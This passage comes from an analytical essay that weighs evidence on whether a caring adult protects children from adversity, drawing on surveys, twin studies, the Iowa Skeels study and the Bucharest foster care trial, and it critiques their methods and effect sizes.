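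All seven studies of social support found a benefit because the reviewers included only studies with a statistically significant benefit. The review therefore shows which factors researchers have found to matter at least once, but not how often they tested a factor and found no significant benefit.

These seven studies have other weaknesses. All of them relied on adults' memories of childhood adversity, and a depressed person may remember their childhood as worse than it was. Much of the support came from spouses, friends and the person's own children, so the studies provide little evidence about having a caring adult at age eight. Parker, Minnis and Ougrin (2024) also pointed out in *Editorial perspective* that all the studies were mediation analyses. Buchanan and colleagues rated the evidence for every group of factors as very low in quality, partly because their rating system starts all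 non-experimental research at "low".

Education did at least as well as social support. The reviewers found that it was linked to better mental health, work, finances and thinking skills, and to a lower risk of maltreating others. Half of the education studies recorded adversity while the participants were still children, which none of the social support studies did.

#### Reviews and studies since 2025

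Studies of children of depressed parents provide better support for the Council's claim. *Factors associated with mental health resilience* (2025) reviews 60 studies with nearly 53,000 participants. The studies covered 70 possible protective factors, 56% of which appeared in only one study. The reviewers found limited evidence for ten factors, three of which concern a parent rather than a teacher or mentor: the relationship between parent and child, support from the other parent, and the parent's positivity.

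The newer evidence on buffering is mixed. *Impact of Positive Childhood Experiences (PCEs)* (2025) reviews studies that add up a child's good experiences, much as an ACE score adds up the bad ones. Higher totals were associated with modestly better mental health between ages 15 and 23. Several of the studies found signs of buffering, but in an earlier review by Han and colleagues, only 7 of 23 studies did.

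*Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health* (2026) reports the reverse of buffering in a survey of 1,571 American adults. People who remembered more family support were less distressed, but this link was weaker among those who remembered more childhood adversity. If that is right, family support helps children less when they face more adversity. But the participants were recalling both the support and the adversity, so I would treat this only as a reason to doubt buffering.

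### Common, reliable or large

The reviews repeatedly list family relationships or social support among the factors linked with doing well. None of them shows that a caring adult is the most common finding, and even if it were, that would not make it the most reliable or the most powerful factor. These invented figures show how a factor can rank differently on how often it is found, how reliable it is and how powerful it is.

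| | Studies that tested it | Studies that found a link | Success rate | Typical effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring adult | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Regular sleep | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Good reading | 12 | 6 | 50% | 0.50 |

A caring adult is by far the most common finding here, with 24 studies, because researchers looked for it so often. Reading has the largest effect, and sleep has the highest success rate, though five studies are too few to trust that rate.

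Researchers look for some protective factors much more than others. Fritz and colleagues found 25 factors related to the young person and only five related to the community, and they warned against concluding that the community matters less. The Council's statement may partly reflect the same uneven attention. Psychologists have asked about parents and other caregivers since the 1970s, so they have had many chances to find that caregivers matter.

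Counting significant results doesn't measure the size of an effect either, because significance depends on the number of people in the study. The samples in the review by Fritz and colleagues ranged from 59 to 6,780 people. A correlation of 0.03 would be significant in the largest sample, although it is too small to matter, while a correlation of 0.25 would not be significant in the smallest. Most of the studies did not report effect sizes for the factors they tested, and the reviewers could not calculate comparable ones, so they could not say which factors help most.

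*The role of social support in reducing the long-term burden* (Buchanan, Newton-Howes and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,265 children born in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1977. Other researchers had recorded the children's adversity as they grew up. Between 18 and 40, the 20% with the most childhood adversity had 6.2 times the odds of major depression of the 20% with the least. They also had less social support, by about half a standard deviation, though the study looked at support in adulthood rather than childhood.

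The researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.98 for support. Their abstract gives no unit, but the ratio is probably per point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. If so, ten more points of support would be associated with 18% lower odds of depression, a worthwhile reduction. But the fifth of people with the most adversity scored only about 5.5 points lower on support than the fifth with the least. Closing that gap would reduce the odds ratio for depression from 6.2 to about 5.6, if support is what lowers the odds.

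## Two British studies of a trusted adult

Between February and September 2015, interviewers went door to door in Wales and three parts of England, asking adults aged 18 to 69 about their childhoods and their current health. Bellis, Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) analysed the answers of 7,047 people in *Does continuous trusted adult support in childhood impart life-course resilience*. They asked people who were doing well and people who were doing badly the same question about a supportive adult, which gave them the figure that is missing from Werner's articles on Kauai.

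The researchers asked people whether, before the age of 18, they had an adult they could trust and talk to about personal problems. They counted only those who said they always did as having a trusted adult, so people who sometimes had such an adult were grouped with people who never did. By this standard, 46.4% of the sample had a trusted adult. The share was 50.9% among people with no ACEs, 50.0% with one, 41.3% with two or three, and 23.4% with four or more.

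These shares help test the claim that most people who do well after a hard childhood had a caring adult. Bellis and colleagues gave everyone a seven-item questionnaire about the past two weeks and classed the lowest scorers, about 15% of the sample, as having low well-being. Of the 726 people with four or more ACEs, about 469 did not have low well-being, and only about 170 had always had a trusted adult. Even if all 170 were among the 469, they would make up only 36% of that group, so most people who did well on this measure after heavy adversity had not always had such an adult. Counting adults who were there some of the time might reverse that result. Avoiding low well-being is also a much easier standard to meet than the one Werner's 72 children met.

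### Is there a buffering effect?

Bellis and colleagues divided people into eight groups by number of ACEs and whether they had always had a trusted adult. They compared each group with a reference group of people who had a trusted adult and no ACEs, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, region and current neighbourhood deprivation. Among people with four or more ACEs, the odds of low well-being were 3.27 times the reference group's for those with a trusted adult and 8.32 times for those without.

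Most of the 8.32 reflects the ACEs. Dividing it by 3.27 gives 2.54, the factor associated with lacking a trusted adult. Among people with no ACEs, the factor is 2.44, almost the same. The table gives the result of this division for each outcome.

| Odds without a trusted adult, relative to odds with one | No ACEs | One | Two or three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low well-being | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.06 | 2.54 |
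| Two or more harmful habits | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 3.58 |
| Daily smoking | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Poor diet | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 2.94 |
| Weekly heavy drinking | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.69 | 1.60 |

Bellis and colleagues published the ratios in the column for people with no ACEs. The others are point estimates calculated here from their odds ratios, and some are based on few people. There is hardly any buffering for low well-being, since lacking the adult multiplies the odds by about the same amount for people with no ACEs as for people with four or more. There does seem to be some buffering for harmful habits, since lacking the adult makes little difference to people with no ACEs but multiplies the odds by about 3.6 for people with four or more.

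The published confidence intervals allow a rough check on whether chance could explain the results. For harmful habits, the ratio in the last column is 3.1 times the ratio in the first, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 6.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For low well-being, the same comparison gives 1.04, with a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.8, so the survey could have missed a moderate buffering effect or a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

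Whether a trusted adult appears to buffer adversity depends on the scale, and odds ratios are only one option. Bellis and colleagues estimated that in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, 23.9% of people with four or more ACEs and a trusted adult had low well-being, compared with 44.4% of those without the adult. Their odds ratios imply 8.8% and 19.0% for people with no ACEs in the same neighbourhoods. The gap is about 20 percentage points with heavy adversity and 10 without, which looks like buffering. But dividing the percentages gives a ratio of 1.9 with heavy adversity and 2.2 without, so on that scale the adult seems to make slightly less difference when adversity is heavy.

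These figures all fit a simple account in which having a trusted adult benefits people generally but matters more in practice to those who had a hard childhood. If well-being follows a bell curve, lacking a trusted adult goes with a drop of about half a standard deviation in both groups (0.48 with no ACEs, 0.57 with four or more). People with four or more ACEs are already closer to the cut-off, so a drop of the same size pushes more of them below it.

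The gap in harmful habits between people with and without a trusted adult is wider among those with four or more ACEs than among those with none, whether measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In the most deprived neighbourhoods, 7.1% of people with four or more ACEs and a trusted adult had two or more such habits, compared with 21.5% of those without the adult. With no ACEs, the implied figures are 4.3% and 4.9%. The pattern comes mainly from diet (eating one portion of fruit and vegetables a day or less) and barely appears in smoking. In the same neighbourhoods, 41.8% of people with four or more ACEs and a trusted adult smoked daily, compared with 47.9% of those without the adult.

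In the paper, people with four or more ACEs and no trusted adult had 32 times the odds of combining low well-being with two or more harmful habits, compared with people who had neither disadvantage. People with four or more ACEs who did have a trusted adult had 4.7 times the odds of the same comparison group, so lacking the adult accounts for a factor of about 6.8. That estimate is uncertain, because the confidence interval around the 4.7 runs from 1.7 to 13.2.

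### What people remember

The survey relied on people's memories of childhood, in some cases fifty years later, so their present mood may have affected their answers. One of the seven well-being questions was about feeling close to other people, so someone who finds it hard to trust others might answer negatively about both the past and the present. Such bias could produce a link between having a trusted adult and well-being at every level of adversity, which is the pattern in the table. Smoking is less a matter of mood, and its link with having a trusted adult is weak, which is consistent with this explanation. Bellis and colleagues suggest that addiction, peer pressure and advertising may explain the weak link instead.

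A later survey gives a stronger reason for doubt. Ashton, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Adult support during childhood*, used the same question in interviews with 2,497 adults in Wales in 2017. Of these, 77.5% said they had always had a trusted adult, compared with 43.7% in the Welsh part of the 2015 survey. Among people with four or more ACEs, the share was 44.4%, compared with 23.4% in the 2015 survey as a whole. Adults of the same ages, surveyed in the same country two years apart, can't have had such different childhoods, so most of the gap must come from how the interviewers put the question, how the researchers sorted the answers, or who agreed to take part.

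Ashton and colleagues also found that, among people with four or more ACEs, 84.5% of those with a trusted adult remembered having supportive friends, compared with 49.7% of those without. This may mean a trusted adult helps a child make friends, or it may equally mean people who remember one good thing about a bad childhood tend to remember others. When the researchers asked who had given support, the biggest difference was between people who named at least one parent and people who named none, so here too the "trusted adult" was often a mother or father.

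The group with four or more ACEs includes people with anywhere from four to nine, and those with a trusted adult may have had fewer or milder ones. Adjusting for deprivation doesn't solve this problem, because the adjustment is based on where people live now, not the homes they grew up in.

*Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health*, the American survey with the opposite result, also relied on memory. One standard deviation more family support was associated with 0.24 standard deviations less distress among people with little adversity (one standard deviation below average), but only 0.10 less among those with a lot. For victimisation, such as abuse or exposure to violence, the figures were 0.27 and 0.11. The results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. The Americans rated their immediate families, which could include the people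 who had hurt them, while the British could think of any adult they trusted.

Neither survey can separate an adult's help from the effect of genes. The American researchers, like Werner before them, called for twin or adoption studies to do that.

### Following twins from 5 to 18

The Environmental Risk (E-Risk) Longitudinal Twin Study follows 2,232 twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. All the pairs are same-sex, and 56% are identical. Researchers visited the families when the children were 5, 7, 10 and 12, and interviewed 93% of the twins again at 18. They recorded abuse, neglect and other adversity as the children grew up, so the results don't depend on adults' memories.

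At 12, the children answered 13 questions about whether they had an adult who looked out for them, whom they trusted, or whom they could tell almost anything. Each answer scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 26. The researchers did not ask who the adult was.

Blangis, Arseneault and colleagues (2024), in *Testing whether multi-level factors protect poly-victimised children against psychopathology in early adulthood*, studied the 720 children who had suffered at least two kinds of victimisation by age 12. For most of them this included domestic violence, bullying or both. They measured symptoms of mental illness at 18, from depression and anxiety to drug dependence and hearing voices, using a single score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

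They tested nine factors that might protect these children:

- the child's IQ, self-control and other planning skills, and temperament
- warmth from the mother, warmth between siblings, the atmosphere at home, and how closely the mother kept track of the child
- trust and cohesion among the neighbours
- a supportive adult

Only having a supportive adult was robustly linked to fewer symptoms. After adjustment for sex, family social class and the family's psychiatric history, one standard deviation more support was associated with 0.15 standard deviations fewer symptoms. With nine tests, one result could easily be significant by chance, but this link remains significant after correcting for that.

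An effect size of 0.15 is about 2.4 points on the symptom scale. The victimised children scored 4.8 points higher than the others after the same adjustments, so an extra standard deviation of support would close about half that gap, if the support was the cause. Neither temperament nor intelligence mattered, which is odd given their importance on Kauai and in Masten's review. This may be because Blangis and colleagues looked only at psychiatric symptoms, and an easy temperament or a quick mind might help more with school and work.

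They found no buffering. Each extra point of support was associated with 0.61 fewer symptom points among the victimised children and 0.52 fewer in the whole cohort, and the interaction test was not significant. The margin of error was wide enough that support could still help victimised children about twice as much as others. Even so, the result is consistent with reading the household survey as evidence of a general benefit for well-being.

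The children rated their own support at 12 and reported their own symptoms at 18, so a child inclined to see the worst in people could report both low support and more symptoms. Blangis and colleagues had data on twins but analysed each child individually and did not control for genes.

### Comparing identical twins

Genes can produce a link between support and mental health even if the support does nothing. Stock, Lacey and colleagues (2024), in *Can a warm and supportive adult protect against mental health problems*, describe three routes:

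- Passive: a mother with depression may show her daughter less warmth and also pass on genes that make depression more likely.
- Evocative: a boy whose genes incline him to be withdrawn or disruptive may put adults off.
- Active: a girl who inherits a tendency to anxiety may spend her time alone, where no adult is on hand to help.

The twins' own answers suggest that genes play a part in support. Scores for adult support correlated at 0.37 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a standard rough estimate of genetic influence, here 30% of the variation. Genes can affect whether a child attracts help, looks for it and notices it.

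Comparing identical twins with each other, known as the twin-difference design, rules out all three routes and anything else the twins share. Stock and colleagues used this design on children who had at least one ACE, and studied both adult support and warmth from the mother. To measure warmth, they asked each mother to talk about each twin for five minutes when the twins were 5 and again when they were 10, and trained raters scored her tone and sympathy.

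The table shows the change in problems, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in support or warmth. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Ordinary comparison | Identical twins | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult support** | | | |
| Emotional problems at 12 | −0.21 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 76% |
| Behaviour problems at 12 | −0.15 | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.01) | 80% |
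| Psychiatric symptoms at 18 | −0.14 | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | 86% |
| **Mother's warmth** | | | |
| Emotional problems at 12 | −0.16 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 94% |
| Behaviour problems at 12 | −0.26 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) | 77% |
| Psychiatric symptoms at 18 | −0.10 | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | 40% |

On average, the link shrank by 81% for adult support and 70% for warmth. Stock and colleagues conclude that genes and family background largely explain the apparent benefit of a supportive adult. Kyriakopoulos, Papadaki and colleagues (2025) relayed this conclusion to clinicians in *Clinical research updates*.

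The effects could be larger than the averages suggest. For adult support, all three confidence intervals include zero, but they also include an effect just over half the size of the ordinary link. The results for warmth varied widely by outcome. Its link with emotional problems vanished, while its link with symptoms at 18 shrank by only 40%. Warmth still had small but significant links with behaviour at 12 and symptoms at 18 after the researchers allowed for differences in the twins' problems at age 5. So a mother's warmth may do a little good that neither genes nor the shared home can explain.

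### How much is measurement error?

Stock and colleagues acknowledge that error in measuring support, which weakens twin comparisons more than ordinary ones, could also have weakened the link. Gustavson and colleagues simulated data with no confounding. With a reliability of 0.7 and a sibling correlation of 0.4, about 90% of samples of 2,000 pairs still showed false signs of confounding.

The 13 answers about adult support had an internal consistency of 0.85. If we take that as their reliability, the ordinary comparison would recover 0.85 of a true effect, and the twin comparison would recover (0.85 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37) = 0.76. Measurement error alone would therefore make the link about 10% smaller in the twin comparison than in the ordinary one, which accounts for a small part of the 81% reduction.

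But internal consistency only measures how well a child's answers agree with each other on one day. A boy who had just quarrelled with his father might rate him poorly on all 13 questions, then give different answers a month later. The score's reliability as a measure of support throughout childhood is therefore probably lower, and the table shows the results for lower values.

| Assumed reliability | Recovered by ordinary comparison | Recovered by identical twins | Shrinkage due to error alone |
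|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 76% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 52% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 0.42 | 42% | 8% | 81% |

With a reliability of 0.6, error alone would cause a shrinkage of 39%, about half of what Stock and colleagues found. Error could explain all of it only if the reliability were as low as 0.42, meaning that more than half of the variation in children's answers was noise. That seems too pessimistic for 13 consistent answers. Confounding probably explains a good part of the shrinkage, though perhaps not as much as 81%.

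Correcting the twin estimates for a reliability of 0.6 gives effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations for adult support. These would be modest benefits, and the intervals in the results are wide enough that the true effects could be zero.

The result for warmth is more fragile. Identical twins' warmth scores correlated at 0.70, so there was much less real difference between them to measure. If the scores had a reliability of 0.77, measurement error could produce the whole 70% shrinkage without any confounding. Two raters of the same recordings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but a mother's scores when the twins were 5 and 10 correlated at only 0.38. Some of that inconsistency is real change over five years, but some must also come from what she happened to say in five minutes.

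### Twin studies that found more

Other twin comparisons have found stronger evidence that support protects children. *Families promote emotional and behavioural resilience to bullying* (Bowes, Maughan and colleagues, 2010) examined bullied children in the same E-Risk cohort. It found that the twin who received more warmth from the mother had fewer behaviour problems than the co-twin, but not fewer emotional problems. Stock and colleagues suggest that a mother's warmth may protect a child from harm done outside the home but not from harm within it. They also found a link with behaviour and none with emotional problems, so the two studies differ mainly on the size of the link with behaviour.

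Crush, Arseneault and colleagues (2020), in *Using discordant twin methods to investigate an environmentally mediated pathway*, also used E-Risk. They studied support from friends and family at 18 and psychotic experiences since age 12, such as hearing voices or believing that someone was spying on them. About 30% of the twins reported at least one. Within identical pairs, the twin who felt better supported by friends was less likely to report any, and the same was true of family support. This held after the researchers allowed for mental health problems at 12.

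So support may help with some problems and not others, or friends may matter more at 18 than adults do at 12. But the twins reported their support and their symptoms in the same interview, and a young woman who suspects that people are plotting against her is unlikely to rate her friends as dependable. Comparing identical twins doesn't solve that problem. Among identical twins who had both suffered several kinds of severe victimisation, the link between support and symptoms was not significant, though there were only 96 of them.

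The newest evidence comes from *A person‐centered and genetically informed approach toward characterizing multidomain resilience* (Bezek, Shewark and colleagues, 2025), which studied 708 twins in Michigan, most of them teenagers, from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty. It used ten measures of mental health, social life and schoolwork to sort the twins into three levels of resilience. Within identical pairs, the twin who reported more involved and nurturing parents tended to be more resilient, with a correlation of 0.25. The twin whose parent reported less conflict with them also tended to be more resilient. Neither link was significantly weaker within identical pairs than across the whole sample.

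This is the best twin evidence that parents make a difference, though a correlation of 0.25 means that differences in nurturance account for only about 6% of the differences in resilience. Two weaknesses would also inflate the link. First, the outcome partly measures parenting, because one of the ten measures of resilience covers the child's relationships with others, and the shorter version that Ashton and colleagues used includes a question about whether parents knew the child well. Second, the researchers measured parenting and resilience at about the same time, so the twin who was doing well may have received more nurturance because they were easier to get on with. Neither weakness applies to the warmth scores in E-Risk, which came from the mothers' own words, years before the symptoms at 18.

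### An adult who helps both twins

Suppose an aunt moves in with six-year-old twins. She pays the rent, gets them to school and listens to them both. Each twin's symptom score ends up five points lower than it would have been without her, and each gives her the top score for support on the questionnaire. Since the twins don't differ in support or symptoms, they add nothing to the twin estimate, even though the aunt helped them both a great deal.

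This need not make the estimate wrong. If an extra point of support helps a child equally whether or not the co-twin gets it too, we can estimate its effect from pairs who differ and apply that estimate to the aunt. But some of her help may not depend on how close each twin feels to her. If she pays the rent or calms their mother, both children benefit, even if only one confides in the aunt. The twin comparison counts such benefits as family background, along with genes and income. Gustavson and colleagues note that sibling comparisons remove shared steps in a causal chain as well as shared confounders. They also warn of carry-over between siblings. For example, a girl who talks things through with a teacher may then comfort her sister at home, which makes the twins more alike.

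Werner described grandparents and older siblings on Kauai who kept a household going while a parent was in hospital. Such help would reach every child in the house. Stock and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about an adult's special bond with one child than about an adult who supports the whole household.

The twin study also compares children who had more support with children who had less, rather than children who had some with children who had none. The children with ACEs scored an average of 23.5 out of 26 for adult support, only 0.7 points below the children without ACEs, so most of them had plenty of support. Two thirds of the cohort counted as having ACEs, because one was enough to qualify. Very few of these twins can have been in serious trouble with nobody to support them, which is the situation the original claim is about.

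## Children in institutions who were given a caregiver

Orphanages have often given children food, shelter and medical care but no adult who looked after them in particular. These children come much closer than the British twins to having no caring adult. In Iowa in the 1930s and in Bucharest from 2001, researchers found caregivers for some of these children and compared them with others who stayed in the institutions.

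### Thirteen children in Iowa

The Iowa study began by accident. Harold Skeels, a psychologist for the state's institutions, tested two baby girls in an orphanage. One had an IQ of 46 at 13 months and did not try to stand. The other had an IQ of 35 at 16 months and hardly responded to toys. Doctors found no physical cause, and Skeels expected both girls to need care for life. The orphanage sent them to an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where they lived on a ward of women aged 18 to 50.

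Six months later Skeels visited the ward and found the girls much improved. Their IQs were now 77 and 87, and a year after that they were 100 and 88. The women played with them for most of the day, and the attendants took them out on their days off and bought them toys.

Skeels wanted to try the same thing with other slow children, but Iowa law did not allow the state to pay ordinary families to board them. The remaining option was to send children to an institution for the "feeble-minded" to make them normal, an idea Skeels and Dye (1939) call "rather fantastic" in *A Study of the Effects of Differential Stimulation on Mentally Retarded Children*. Thirteen children aged 7 to 36 months moved, including the first two. Most were the only small child on their ward, or one of two. The wards competed to have their "baby" walk or talk first.

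The comparison group was 12 children who stayed in the orphanage. The nursery there had one or two adults for 12 to 18 children. At age two, children moved to a cottage where one matron and a few teenage girls looked after 30 to 35 of them.

| | Moved (13 children) | Stayed (12 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at first test | 64.3 | 86.7 |
| Average IQ at last test | 91.8 | 60.5 |
| Change | +27.5 | −26.2 |

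Every child who moved gained, by between 7 and 58 points. All but one of those who stayed lost points.

The size of these changes is hard to trust. IQ on these tests was a child's "mental age" divided by actual age, times 100. One extra month of mental age adds nearly 8 points at 13 months but only 2.5 at 40 months, so a baby's score can change a lot because of one good or bad day. Children with unusually low scores also tend to score higher next time, and those with unusually high scores tend to score lower. Skeels and Dye accepted that this tendency might explain part of the change. But it would move both groups towards the same average, so it could not by itself make them swap places.

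How the researchers chose the children and the final scores is a bigger problem. They did not assign the children at random. The study period for each moved child ended once the child tested as normal, so the last test was more likely to fall on a good day. The researchers picked the comparison group only after analysing the results for the moved children, and included only children still in the orphanage at about four. The orphanage tried to place children with families as soon as it could, so children who were doing well may have been more likely to leave before that age.

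Later tests suggest that the gains were not just luck on the final test. Psychologists retested seven of the moved children after they left the wards, and the children's average score was 98, compared with 96 at the end of the study.

The 13 children who moved provide the most useful comparison for the claim about one caring adult. Nine of them had a close bond with one or two adults who behaved like parents, and they gained an average of 33.8 IQ points. The other four had friendly but looser ties with several adults, and gained 7, 7, 19 and 20 points. The nine started with an average IQ of 63 and the four with 66, so a lower starting point can't explain much of the gap.

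All 13 had left the orphanage for a livelier place, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the bond. But the two children who gained only 7 points had spent a year and a half on a ward with 8 to 12 other young children, where the attendant had less time for each. They later moved to wards where they were the only small child, and Skeels and Dye report "marked gains" within six months. However, their scores rose by only 8 and 4 points between their last two tests. Skeels and Dye also don't explain whether they judged the bonds before seeing the scores. Babies who were learning quickly may also have been easier to bond with.

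### The Iowa children as adults

Skeels traced both groups about twenty years later and published the results in 1966. All 13 of the moved children were supporting themselves or had a working spouse, according to the TCJ's *‘Adult Status of Children with Contrasting Early Experience’ by Harold M. Skeels*, an online summary of his monograph. Half of them had finished at least 12th grade, the last year of American high school, while the median for the comparison group was below third grade.

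The Iowa Board of Control of State Institutions' *An Interim Brief on the NIMH-Iowa Follow-up Studies* (1964) adds that 11 of the 13 had married and four had gone to college for at least a year. The girl who had started with an IQ of 35 finished high school and had two sons. In the comparison group, one had died in an institution as a teenager, five were still wards of the state, and two had married. About half of the comparison group had jobs, nearly all of them unskilled.

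Measurement error in infant tests can't explain differences this large, but adoption also contributed to them, along with the care the women gave on the wards. Families adopted 11 of the 13 children. The children spent an average of about a year and a half on the wards, and most then spent the rest of childhood with adoptive parents. The women's care may have mattered mainly because it raised the children's scores enough for the orphanage to consider them fit for adoption. The two who were never adopted also supported themselves as adults, though two cases are too few to show much.

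The state also limited the adult lives of the comparison group. It kept several in institutions, and doctors sterilised three of the four women in their late teens. So the group's low number of marriages and children partly reflects officials' later decisions.

### The Bucharest trial

Romania's communist government, which fell in 1989, left very large numbers of abandoned children in state institutions. Studies elsewhere had found that children adopted from institutions did better than those who stayed, but families may have chosen the healthier children. To avoid this bias, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned children to foster care or continued institutional care.

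Nelson and colleagues screened 187 children in Bucharest's six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions (*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, 2007). The remaining 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual. The city had almost no foster care at the time, so they recruited 56 families themselves. They paid the foster parents, gave them regular help from social workers, and encouraged them to commit to the child as their own. They also followed 72 children of similar ages who lived with their birth families.

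The children were 21 months old on average when they entered foster care. The table gives their average scores on tests of mental development at 42 months and IQ at 54 months. On both tests, 100 is about average for a child's age.

| | 42 months | 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Care as usual | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Foster care, all | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| – placed before 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| – placed at 18 to 24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
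| – placed at 24 to 30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| – placed after 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 |

Foster care raised scores by 8.6 points (0.62 standard deviations) at 42 months and 7.7 points (0.47 standard deviations) at 54 months. Because children were assigned to foster care at random, neither their temperament nor foster parents' preference for certain children can explain the gains. At 54 months, the foster children still scored 28 points below children who had never lived in an institution, so foster care had closed only about a fifth of the gap.

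The trial probably understates how much a family can help. Its researchers did not stop the authorities from finding families for children assigned to care as usual, and 31 of the 51 tested at 54 months had already left the institutions. Nelson and colleagues still counted them in the care-as-usual group, because sorting children by where they ended up would have undone the random assignment. All but 13 of that group had moved to a family by age 18, so the later results largely compare children who got a good family early with children who got one late.

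Even allowing for this, the 8-point difference is far smaller than the one in Iowa, where the two groups moved apart by 54 points. The orphanages and the tests were different, but much of the Iowa result may have come from how Skeels and Dye chose the children and the scores.

### Does it matter when the caregiver arrives?

Children who entered foster care before age two scored higher at 42 months than those who entered later. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a score 0.85 points lower on that test. At 54 months, the difference was 0.59 points per month, which could be due to chance.

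Children placed earlier had also been with their foster families for longer when the psychologists tested them. To separate the effect of age at placement from that of time in foster care, Nelson and colleagues compared children placed before and after 18 months of age, after both groups had spent about a year and a half in foster care. The early group averaged 89.6 and the late group 83.1, but the early group had only 14 children and the difference was not significant. They concluded that earlier placement is better, but did not claim to have found an age after which recovery becomes much harder.

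The evidence of a time limit is stronger for the stress response. The Bucharest researchers later gave stressful tasks to 48 children from the foster care group, 43 from care as usual and 47 who had grown up in families. Those in care as usual had abnormally weak responses in cortisol and in the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart. The foster children's responses were close to normal. But foster care improved the cortisol response only in children placed before 24 months. It improved the response of the parasympathetic system, which slows the heart, only in those placed before 18 months.

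A stronger stress response counts as recovery here, although a parent's company lowers a child's cortisol in the laboratory. Both results make sense if a child needs early care to develop a normal stress response, which a trusted adult can then calm. Good care at 12 may not make up for missing early care. Among children who had lived in institutions, the sympathetic response stayed weak even in those who received high-quality care at that age. The researchers did not randomly assign the care at 12, so this is only a correlation.

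### What lasted and what did not recover

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combined nearly 20 years of results, up to when the children were 16 to 18. Foster care had its largest effects, of 0.35 to 0.60 standard deviations, on IQ and on two attachment disorders, reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder. Children with the first rarely turn to any adult for comfort, and children with the second will readily go off with a stranger. Foster care also improved growth and reduced anxiety and low mood, and it reduced aggression and rule-breaking in adolescence. The analysis found no overall benefit for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The benefits of foster care hardly faded as the children grew older, though the added benefit of earlier placement diminished.

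*The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* reports that half of the children who had lived in institutions had a psychiatric disorder at 16, compared with 15% of those who had not. The rate was significantly lower among those who went into foster care early than among those who stayed in institutions longer.

There is also some evidence of buffering. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* found that foster care protected children against the effect of later stressful events on their behaviour. Children were randomly assigned to foster care, but the stressful events were not random, so this evidence is stronger than the surveys' but weaker than the trial's main results.

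At 18, the foster care group had the everyday skills typical of age 15.2, on average, compared with age 12.5 for the care-as-usual group. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution (Hedrih, 2026, *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*). Better care at 12 and 16 statistically accounted for some of the benefit. But staff who knew the families rated that care, and capable teenagers may prompt better care from their foster mothers.

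More than half of the foster children had left their original foster family by age 16 to 18. Those who stayed did better in adolescence, even though the two groups had been similar in IQ, growth and symptoms at the start. This supports the emphasis on a stable adult, but families may also have found it harder to keep a child who was becoming difficult.

The latest follow-up, at about age 22, is *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026). The 47 people in the foster care group had no clear advantage on any measure over the 46 from care as usual, and they were worse off on two, with a higher body mass index and larger waists. Children who catch up quickly in growth after deprivation tend to have this problem. The researchers had expected the foster care group to have healthier hearts and metabolisms.

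### Was the trial ethical?

The obvious objection is that the researchers left 68 children in institutions they already suspected were harmful. Nelson and colleagues replied that the Romanian authorities had invited the study, that experts had not settled whether foster care was better in every respect, and that the children in care as usual lost nothing they would otherwise have had. They also promised never to return a foster child to an institution. According to Scientific American's *Tragedy Leads to Study of Severe Child Neglect*, some Romanian officials still believed that the state raised abandoned children better than families did.

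I find the point about alternatives stronger than the point about uncertainty, because almost none of the 136 children would have had a foster family in 2001 without the trial. Romania later banned placing children under two in institutions unless they were severely disabled.

### Replacing an environment and adding one person

The Bucharest trial is strong evidence that moving a deprived child to a committed caregiver improves the child's development. The caregiver was probably the most important part of the move, but not the only part. In the institutions, children ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed timetable, with little to play with and few people to talk to. A foster child got a home, different food, toys, ordinary conversation and a neighbourhood all at once, so the weight gain may not be due to the caregiver relationship alone.

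The Iowa children had a similar change. As soon as they could walk, they went to the institution's kindergarten in the mornings. They also had a playground, music and trips to town.

In both places, researchers replaced a bad environment with a better one. The foster children in Bucharest, for example, no longer lived in the institution. Mentoring adds a person to a child's environment but leaves the rest the same, so a boy who sees a mentor on Saturday still goes home to the same father.

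The time each child gets from these adults also differs greatly. The figures below are based on rough assumptions that a foster parent or institution caregiver is with the child for 10 waking hours a day, a teacher has a class of 25 for 950 hours a year, and a mentor visits for two hours a week. Only the ratio of 12 children to each caregiver in the Bucharest institutions comes from a source, *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*.

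| | Hours a year with the child | Children sharing the adult | Hours per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster parent | 3,650 | 1 | 3,650 |
| Institution caregivers | 3,650 | 12 | 304 |
| Teacher | 950 | 25 | 38 |
| Mentor | 104 | 1 | 104 |

On these assumptions, a foster parent spends as much time with a child in 11 days as a mentor does in a year. A child who entered foster care at 22 months would have spent about 9,700 hours with the foster parent by 54 months, which would take a mentor more than 90 years.

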